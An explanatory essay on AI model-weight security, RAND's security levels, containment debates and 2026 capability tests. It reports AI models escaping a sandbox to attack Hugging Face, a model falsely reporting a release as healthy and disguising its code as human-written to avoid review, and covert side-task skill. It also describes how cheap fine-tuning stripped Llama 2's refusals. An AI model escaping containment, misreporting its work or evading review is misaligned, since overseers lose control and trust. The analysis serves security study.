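# Does Weak AI Excuse Weak Security, and Will Security Tighten as AI Grows More Capable?

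## What does an AI company have to secure, and how is the strength of its security measured?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend large sums to train AI models, and each finished model is a very large file that someone could copy. AI security means protecting these files, and the research secrets behind them, from theft and tampering. Security specialists have warned that the companies' protections are too weak to withstand an attack by a capable state. A common reply is that today's models are too limited for this weakness to matter, and that the companies will tighten security as the models improve. Whether that reply is right depends partly on what a thief would gain and on what counts as tighter security.

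### What a thief gets

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's consent. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described weights as massive matrices that companies mostly kept in data centres, though some copies were still on researchers' laptops.

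The file is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would need the chips, the training data and the developer's unpublished methods. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan for how the numbers connect. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and might be deducible from the file itself. The report put the cost of running a model of that generation below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion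 tokens of output.

A thief who has a model's weights can run them, while most stolen secrets are harder to use. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), Ladish, who had helped build the information security team at Anthropic, said that China stole the plans of the F-35 fighter and learned a good deal from them, but could not feed them into a 3D printer and get an aircraft, because so much of the manufacturing skill was never written down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 work, calls what a thief gains from weights "immediate, deployable capability" and contrasts it with stolen research methods, which help a rival only if the rival can afford to train its own models.

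Stolen weights give a thief most of the value of one training run but little of the developer's ability to do another. Ladish thought OpenAI would have survived the theft of GPT-4's weights. In his view, the thief could have launched a successful competitor, probably outside the United States, and still have struggled to train the next model, which also takes source code and experienced engineers.

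Once a model's weights leak, the company can't take them back. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its model LLaMA on request, and within a couple of weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download.

### Why the safeguards don't survive the theft

Developers restrain their models in two main ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run filters and monitoring on their own servers to check what customers ask and what the model answers. A thief who steals the model's weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove the trained refusals with further training.

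Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, tried this in 2023 on Llama 2-Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published after putting considerable effort into its safety training. The researchers used a language model that no longer refused requests to write many examples of harmful questions with answers that complied. They then trained Llama 2-Chat a little further on those examples, which cost a couple of hundred dollars. The resulting model lost its refusals but kept its general ability to follow instructions. The method worked on both a smaller version and the largest, which has 70 billion weights. The researchers tested the result with requests for hacking code, harassment and dangerous materials, among others.

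Ladish's explanation was an intuition rather than a worked-out mechanism. He suggested that safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to reveal it, so a few contrary examples are enough to make the model reveal it again.

He added that Llama 2 would answer anything once its refusals were removed, but that it was "just not that smart", and much of its output was therefore of little use to a criminal. People who defend light security for weak models rely on the same observation.

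### Security, containment and safeguards

Public argument about "AI safety measures" tends to run together three jobs that call for different tools.

*Security* keeps outside hackers and the company's own staff from stealing or tampering with the weights and research secrets. *Containment* limits what the model can reach or do, typically with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a developer trains or tests a model, often without internet access. If the model finds a way from the sandbox to the internet, containment has failed, even if no weights or secrets have left the company. *Safeguards* hinder harmful use by customers. A customer who gets a chatbot to write malicious software has beaten the safeguards but has not breached the company's security.

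The argument that weak models need only weak protection is about security and containment. Safeguards are relevant mainly because they become worthless if the model is stolen.

The categories overlap in places. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model. In distillation, a customer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, giving it some of the original's abilities. No one breaks in, and the best chance of detecting it may be the same monitoring that catches abusive customers.

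Security and containment overlap more heavily. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the strongest grade of protection, argues that companies should treat their models as a new type of insider threat. The term normally means a person with legitimate access who steals or helps someone else steal, because of a grudge, a bribe or blackmail, or because a foreign service planted them in the job. Ladish saw several defences that work against both disloyal employees and misbehaving models. A company can split permissions so that no single person or system can get the weights out, and it can search its logs for odd behaviour without knowing in advance who is behind it. It can also physically limit how much data can leave the building by cable, which slows a spy and a model equally because the weights fill terabytes.

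In Ladish's view, persuasion makes containing a model different from guarding against a human spy. A spy can rarely talk several colleagues into joining the plot, but a very persuasive model that works with staff every day might, and Ladish knew of nobody preparing for that. He thought an isolated network with several layers of defence could still hold a model somewhat better at hacking than the best human. Thiergart expects no containment to hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment is worth building because it gains time.

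### RAND's five levels

Before 2024, companies and governments had no common way to measure how well a developer protected its models' weights. Several companies had promised to protect models in proportion to their dangers, but they had not set out concrete plans for the security measures involved. To create a shared vocabulary, RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including six national-security officials and fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies (developers of models at or near the highest capability reached so far), and checked what they heard against the public record of past attacks.

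The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or finding passwords left in public code. Others include bribery, extortion, a $180 USB cable that lets its buyer control a device remotely and, at the extreme, armed break-in and military takeover. The vast majority of these attacks have happened somewhere.

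Next, experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers relied heavily on these scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. If a route scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the defences against it went into the benchmark for the lowest level meant to withstand that class. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that prepares only for criminals may leave all eight open. The researchers then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, mainly to add backup defences in case one failed.

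The strength of a company's security can be measured on a scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one class of attacker. The attacker's budget at SL5 is a million times the budget at SL1.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can spend on one operation | Typical measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opened the weights |
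| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme |
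| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use; eight independent layers |

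The levels are cumulative, and strength in one place does not make up for a weakness in another. If a company has excellent firewalls but has forgotten a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, the weights are only as secure as that machine.

RAND's security levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. It groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

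At SL3, even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights directly. They may send text in and get text out, or use narrow functions that allow further training, and the security team must certify each function as hard to abuse. Banning copies of the file would not be enough, because an engineer could repeatedly call a function that returns a single weight until the whole model had leaked.

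At SL4, the benchmark requires specialised hardware to enforce the limits at the critical points, where software and general-purpose hardware are no longer considered trustworthy. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

### What a level does not measure

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A claim that a company is at SL3 is an expert's opinion about which attackers it could probably stop. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and noted that no one states these levels publicly.

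RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most to the argument about AI. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed on whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. The definitions reflect some of this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

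A system that is "likely" to defeat a single attack may still fail if the attacker can try again. If it defeats 95 of every 100 operations of a given class, twenty independent attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 class in a year, across all their targets. A company that knows of no theft by a state can't conclude that its defences are good, because it may not have been targeted or may have failed to notice a theft. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

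RAND's scale covers little besides the theft of model weights, leaving out tampering with a model, misuse through the ordinary customer interface, and the protection of source code and training data. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for research methods. Using both scales, a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

A high security level is also weak evidence that a developer contains its models well. The attackers RAND considers are people with budgets to spend, and its benchmarks are for protecting a file, the model's weights. Some of the measures, especially the limit on outgoing data, would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out. But a running model acts through the tools and network connections its developer has given it, and a developer can configure those badly even if the weights are very well protected.

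The 2024 benchmarks and the 2026 extension describe roughly which measures a developer will probably need to stop a given class of attacker, but the scale doesn't determine how much security a company should have. Whether a particular model should be protected from a class of attacker depends on what those attackers could do with it, and therefore on how capable the model is.

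## What is the argument that weak models need only weak security, and when is it sound?

The argument grew out of an older debate about "boxing", a form of containment in which an AI system runs in isolation so that it can't do harm outside. People now make the same argument about protecting models from theft.

### The debate about boxing

Early writers on the dangers of very capable AI mostly assumed that its builders would try to isolate it, and asked whether the isolation would hold. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which he hoped might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people still benefited from its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that human gatekeepers could resist persuasion. He tested this in a private chat, playing a confined AI while another person played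 the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper let him out, despite standing to lose $20 by doing so.

By 2020 many researchers had concluded that no box would hold a powerful AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of such arguments, includes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. But a developer only needs an answer for the models it runs, and the proof doesn't show that a particular sandbox will fail to hold a particular model.

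Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked whether cheaper containment could still reduce the risk. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They sorted containment measures by cost:

- Light measures cost a developer about as much as adopting a software library. An off-switch within easy reach is cheaper still.
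- Medium measures noticeably reduce the system's performance or make it harder to develop.
- Heavy measures severely limit its usefulness. A developer could, for example, restrict a system to answering a few multiple-choice questions, which would stop it from talking its way out but also from doing most useful work.

They wrote that for the AI research of 2016, "nothing beyond light containment measures seem necessary or likely to be adopted". They thought light measures would probably not be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

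Five years later, OpenAI gave a language model live access to the web, during training as well as in use. The model, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the internet. It could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. With forms, OpenAI's researchers explained in *WebGPT* (2021), the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and training would probably have reinforced this behavior. They accepted that a capable enough system might get around the limits, but judged WebGPT's abilities "far below what would be required". They also thought the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as models improved.

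In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote that following links could have side effects, but that the model did not appear "anywhere near capable enough to dangerously exploit these side-effects". It added that the risks would grow as models became more capable and that it was working on internal safeguards against them.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall sceptics telling them that "nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action". Now, they write, "Labs are making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet". Developers also let models run arbitrary code, and the limits they put on that code often fail.

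They argue that isolation conflicts with the reason for building AI. A computer buried in concrete is safe but can't cure a disease or earn money, and any channel that lets a system do useful work also lets it do harm. If they are right, the pressure to relax the isolation will grow as models become more useful, which is also when they become more dangerous.

### An excuse and a prediction

OpenAI defended WebGPT by arguing that the model was too weak to cause much harm, and by predicting that protection would rise as models grew more dangerous. Researchers can check the first claim by testing the model, but they can't check the prediction that way because it is about what companies will do later, under commercial pressures that may be quite different.

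The excuse that a weak model needs only weak security was probably sound for WebGPT. Even some critics of the project agreed that GPT-3 with a browser was not dangerous. But the excuse would have been just as sound if OpenAI had planned to connect every later model to more tools with fewer limits. So the fact that a weak model is harmless is almost no evidence that its developer will secure a strong one.

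Security can also improve and still be inadequate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July 2026, an OpenAI model under test hacked its way out of an environment that should have had no internet access and attacked another company.

The prediction is easy to confuse with a recommendation. The WebGPT researchers wrote that the burden of proof *should* rise, and most critics would agree. But they did not name an ability that would end a model's web access, or a person who would decide. (Companies later tried to fill this gap with if-then commitments, promises to adopt a stated protection when a model reaches a stated level of ability.)

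People were making the prediction well before WebGPT. Around 2014, a forum post called *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* proposed keeping the first AGIs in strict isolation and learning from them. One commenter thought that by the time anyone started building such systems "we'll know, and we'll be able to prepare procedures". Another expected developers to care more about speed than safety, because armies and corporate laboratories both have rivals. They disagreed about how developers would behave, and could have done so while agreeing completely about how weak AI was in 2014.

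One defence of WebGPT gives a reason to doubt the prediction that security will tighten as AI grows more capable. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that more capable models need less access to the outside world to cause harm, so restrictions have to be heavy to bring a meaningful benefit. He thought the burden of heavy restrictions on research was hard to justify. If so, a company that finds effective containment too burdensome for a weak model will find it even more burdensome for a strong one. Hilton did favour careful evaluation and monitoring, and he thought early experiments would reveal problems "while the stakes are still low". That is a reason to expect developers to understand the risks better, but they could do so without containing their models.

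The argument also works differently for theft. The harm a contained model can do depends on its abilities and the tools its developer has given it, but a thief can connect a stolen model to other software and run many copies. A model that could never escape by itself may therefore still be useful to a criminal. But a stolen copy doesn't improve unless the thief improves it, and newer models soon overtake it, which limits the damage from losing a weak one.

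### Security in proportion to expected loss

The strongest form of the argument is that a company should spend more on security only while each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability). By this standard, weak security can be enough for a weak model even if the model's theft would do some harm.

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2002, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a company has one set of information to protect. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. Let *v* be the chance that an attack gets through the company's existing defences, so that the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends a further amount *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S(z,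 v)*. The company should choose the *z* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The first part is the loss avoided and the second is the money spent. The best *z* is where the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for *S*. In both, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent (*e* is the constant 2.718...). A simple case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of success by the same proportion, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best spending is then ln(*kvL*)/*k* if *kvL* is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, and it reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

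Suppose a company is certain to face an attack on its model, the attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, and every extra $5 million spent on security halves that chance.

| Loss if the model is stolen | Expected loss before extra spending | Best extra spending | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $4 million | None | 20% |
| $100 million | $20 million | $7.4 million | 7.2% |
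| $10 billion | $2 billion | $40.6 million | 0.07% |

For the $20 million model, the first extra dollar spent on security would prevent only about 55 cents of expected loss, so the company is right to spend nothing more. For the $10 billion model, it should spend far more, but still only 2 per cent of the expected loss, well below the 37 per cent ceiling on sensible spending.

The result depends on assumptions that fit AI companies rather badly. The most important, about the shape of *S*, is that the first dollars bring the largest benefit and later ones steadily less. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that some formulas satisfying Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions justify spending up to half of the expected loss, and Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37 per cent limit holds for a broad class of formulas but not for all. Protection against a state may not follow this pattern of diminishing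 returns. A single gap, such as a forgotten copy of the weights, can undo the rest of the work, so the first $30 million might achieve almost nothing against a state and the next $10 million a great deal. A company that adds a little security with each new model could spend heavily for years and still be vulnerable to a state.

The model also covers a single period in which spending buys protection immediately, although some defences take years to build. It holds the threat fixed, whereas a more valuable AI model will probably attract better-funded attackers. It includes only losses that the company itself bears. If other people bore $9.9 billion of the $10 billion loss in the example, a self-interested company would spend $7.4 million instead of $40.6 million. Gordon and Loeb also left out catastrophic losses, which are the losses that worry people most about future AI.

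Proportionality can even excuse weak security for a strong model. In one of the two families, the optimal amount to spend on security falls again when information is extremely vulnerable, because protecting it costs more than the protection saves. A company that expects a determined state to get in regardless of its defenses could use the same reasoning to stop trying to keep it out. So even if everyone applies the principle correctly, security won't necessarily rise with capability.

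Some critics of the companies also think security should be proportionate to risk. In the late summer of 2025, AI Lab Watch judged SL3 appropriate for the models of the time in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Its concern was that criminals might steal the weights and copies would then spread. Real assurance would have required SL5, the top level, but AI Lab Watch thought that even a safety-focused company should not be the only one to adopt it, partly because less careful rivals would overtake that company.

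### Five conditions for the whole defence

The full defence of light security is that it is acceptable now and that stronger security will be in place when models need it. Both claims are true only if five conditions hold.

1. Present models are weak enough. Neither a thief nor the model itself can do serious harm under the protection the company has today. A model's average ability doesn't settle this, because one dangerous skill may be enough.

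2. Someone notices a dangerous capability before it does harm. Babcock and colleagues warned that the first system with human-level general intelligence might come as a surprise, out of a design for some narrower task, and might run without suitable precautions. They imagined a system trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. It learns to exploit bugs in the game, then bugs in the software that runs the game, and ends up executing code on the server. Testing is the obvious way to get a warning, but in their words "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

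3. The company can raise protection in the time left. If a defence takes two years to build and the dangerous model is eighteen months away, the company needed to start six months ago, when its models were weaker still.

4. Companies will in fact pay for the protection. They may know what to do, and have time to do it, and still decide that a competitor's progress makes the cost unacceptable. AI Lab Watch thought this the likely outcome: "Strong security is costly and current plans are likely to be abandoned".

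5. Protecting the leading models still matters while other developers publish theirs. A thief gains only what the stolen model adds to models that anyone can download. If published models were just as capable, light security would do little harm, but there would also be little point in tightening it later. The promise of future security has value only if the best closed models stay meaningfully ahead, or if they contain something else worth protecting.

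The excuse for weak security now needs only the first condition. The prediction that security will tighten needs all five, so the whole defence is less certain than any one of them. If each condition were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 33 per cent. In practice they are not independent. For example, a frightening but limited accident would alert companies to a dangerous capability and also make them more willing to pay for protection. A race between companies would leave less time for security and make them less willing to use it for that purpose.

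### The case for early habits and wide margins

Critics of proportionality argue that a company should protect its models more heavily than their present abilities seem to require. One reason is that nobody can measure those abilities precisely. A participant in the 2014 discussion wrote, "Low confidence means stronger safety requirements, not the other way around". Another reason is that a company can't undo the theft of a dangerous model, whereas if it overprotects a harmless one, it loses money and some convenience but can relax its security later.

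Habits are another reason. Staff who are used to open internet connections build their tools and routines around them, and may resist or evade later restrictions. Babcock and colleagues noted that even when a company physically disconnects a system from outside networks, its developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. Customers also come to depend on connected products, so isolation may be more expensive for a company that waits.

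Delaying stronger security also puts future models at risk of theft. An intruder who enters a company's network while security is light can keep his access and steal a later, more valuable model. The potential loss therefore includes every model the company trains before it finds and removes him.

A proportionalist can accept much of this and include it in the calculation. Suppose the invented company, whose model would cost $100 million if stolen, allows a 5 per cent chance that the model is far more dangerous than it looks and that the true loss would be $10 billion. Its best extra spending then rises from $7.4 million to about $20 million. Counting the risk to future models from a hidden intruder would raise the figure again. On this view, a wide margin of safety is proportionate once the company accounts for its uncertainty.

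But a proportionalist denies that every imaginable danger justifies heavy protection. Another participant in the 2014 discussion said that he wouldn't use his resources to guard against an exotic disease, however horrible, when more likely risks could cripple him. Heavy containment also limits what people can learn. Other participants pointed out that people learned to use electricity, aeroplanes and nuclear power safely through careful experiment, and doubted that anyone could work out how to secure AI before seeing how it was built.

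The argument then depends largely on whether weak systems give useful warning about strong ones. Commenters debated this under Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), though they were discussing whether AI systems would do what their developers intended, not theft. One feared problems where "things look fine early on, and go wrong later". Another answered that "there are always precursors", and gave the example of the first moon landing, which succeeded on the first try but only after many attempts at similar things.

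It seems plausible that minor containment failures will come before serious ones. A weak model that tries to escape its sandbox will often fail clumsily and leave a record that its developer can study. Early incidents are a poorer guide to theft, which a company may never notice.

How long a security measure takes to build matters as much as how burdensome it is. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was enough for the systems of 2016, but urged researchers to start work on stronger containment immediately, because standards have long lead times and software usually needs years of inspection before people trust it with safety. A proportionalist can agree with them. Measures that impose little burden are worth adopting early, and slow ones are worth starting early because a company that waits for a clear danger will finish them too late. The disagreement is about measures that are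 burdensome but quick to introduce, such as cutting a model off from the internet. A company can reasonably postpone those while its models are weak, as long as it can reliably tell when the models are no longer weak.

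## Are today's models still weak enough for light security to be safe?

Light security is safe only if the model is weak, and it stays safe only if someone notices in time when models become dangerous. By December 2026 the leading models could break into poorly defended computer networks without human help, and Anthropic was no longer confident that its best model couldn't replace the rare experts a weapons programme needs. Models from four companies had also entered other organisations' systems, mostly during tests, and the public often found out months later.

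### Breaking into computer networks

OpenAI grades the hacking ability of its models. Under its Preparedness Framework (2025), a "High" model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A "Critical" model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. By August OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. On 1 September it graded GPT-6 Astra as Critical, just under seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

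A developer that grades its own models may be too lenient or too cautious, so outside tests are a useful check. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

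A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

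AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI did not know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

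The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

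That is still enough to make light security unsafe. Plenty of organisations have small, weakly defended networks, and someone with a stolen copy of the model could attack many of them at once and try again after each failure. A thief would also face no filters. Anthropic sells its later model to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted partners as Mythos 5. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who stole the weights of the public version would also have the restricted one.

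### Codes that protect the internet

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematical scrambling that keeps messages and files private, while testing unreleased models. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA and two other federal bodies added in a joint statement that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

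These statements are compatible, but outsiders can't judge from them how serious the discovery is. The companies have withheld their methods, and a US official said only that the warning was about a different finding from one Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption took the warning as a comment on the speed of mathematical progress and not as a sign that encryption had failed. The two companies also say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and they are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards.

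Even so, a model's discoveries can themselves be dangerous. CBS News noted that any code-breaking methods the companies discover may be vulnerable to theft. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights, but they would do almost nothing to protect a code-breaking method, which might fit in a short document. Spies could also use a stolen method on old messages, because intelligence agencies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

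### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and make success materially more likely.

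The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant-disease specialist, but two of the other three produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. These results are impressive, but no pair worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' guess. With only six pairs, the ranking could also partly reflect who happened to be in each one.

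Anthropic's chemistry trial compared seven people who had the model with only three who didn't. The model helped significantly, but it also made arithmetic errors, lost track of constraints in long sessions and presented made-up figures as confidently as sourced ones. Anthropic found it weak at open-ended invention, which is a large part of what CB-2 covers.

The best evidence on the other side is a laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. About four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

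This trial is a good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 could turn novices into skilled laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about Mythos 5, which is about a year newer, or about how much models help experts, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

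AI models' scores on biology tests have risen much faster than any proven effect on laboratory work. AISI found that models passed the average score of PhD holders on its biology questions in 2024 and now score far higher. But the questions test knowledge, including knowledge of experimental design and technique, and a would-be attacker can fail for many reasons besides lack of knowledge.

Anthropic's safeguards show how quickly a model's weakness can stop justifying light security. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company gave models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lighter biological safeguards because it thought they couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. It tightened the rules for newer models that could. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists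 had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company banned the accounts but could not establish that the scientists intended harm or that anyone would have built a weapon.

Later models have not settled the question. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reaches the same conclusion about that model "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that this conclusion depends heavily on slow, expensive tests run by people, and that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

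### Why Anthropic still rates the risk as low

Despite all this, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons made with Mythos 5 as low, though higher than for any of its earlier models. It had added filters that block advanced biology questions, and it gave only vetted users access to the unfiltered model. But it acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

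That admission fits a December report in the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Reuters' account, carried by Daily Sabah, said the claim came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it.

Anthropic also justified its rating by saying that it did not believe capable states were making such theft a priority, and did not think the risk of such access was higher than for other models already on the market. Both may be true, but neither means that the model is weak. In terms of Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, Anthropic's estimate of the expected loss is low because it assumes an attack is unlikely, though it concedes that an attack might well succeed. A company can see only part of what foreign intelligence services are doing, and their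 priorities can change faster than it can build better defences.

Anthropic has better support for its low rating of a different danger, that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases the rating on four claims: its models probably can't do much in secret, the expected harm from their known faults is low, severe hidden faults that affect everything a model does are very unlikely, and the company's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. Mythos 5's mistakes make the claim about secrecy easier to believe. The model once reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. Another time, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and Anthropic found out.

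Anthropic still raised this rating from "very low" to "low" in August because of incidents during security tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may be better at hiding what they do than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. It later found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

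### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's models left a sandbox that should have had no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because it believed the sandbox would hold, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). But the sandbox had an unknown flaw, and no further barrier stopped the models. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (copies of a model that act on their own through software tools) had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

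Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises run by an outside firm. The models' safeguards against hacking had been deliberately switched off for the exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had no procedure for checking that the environment was closed and no monitoring that could intervene during a test.

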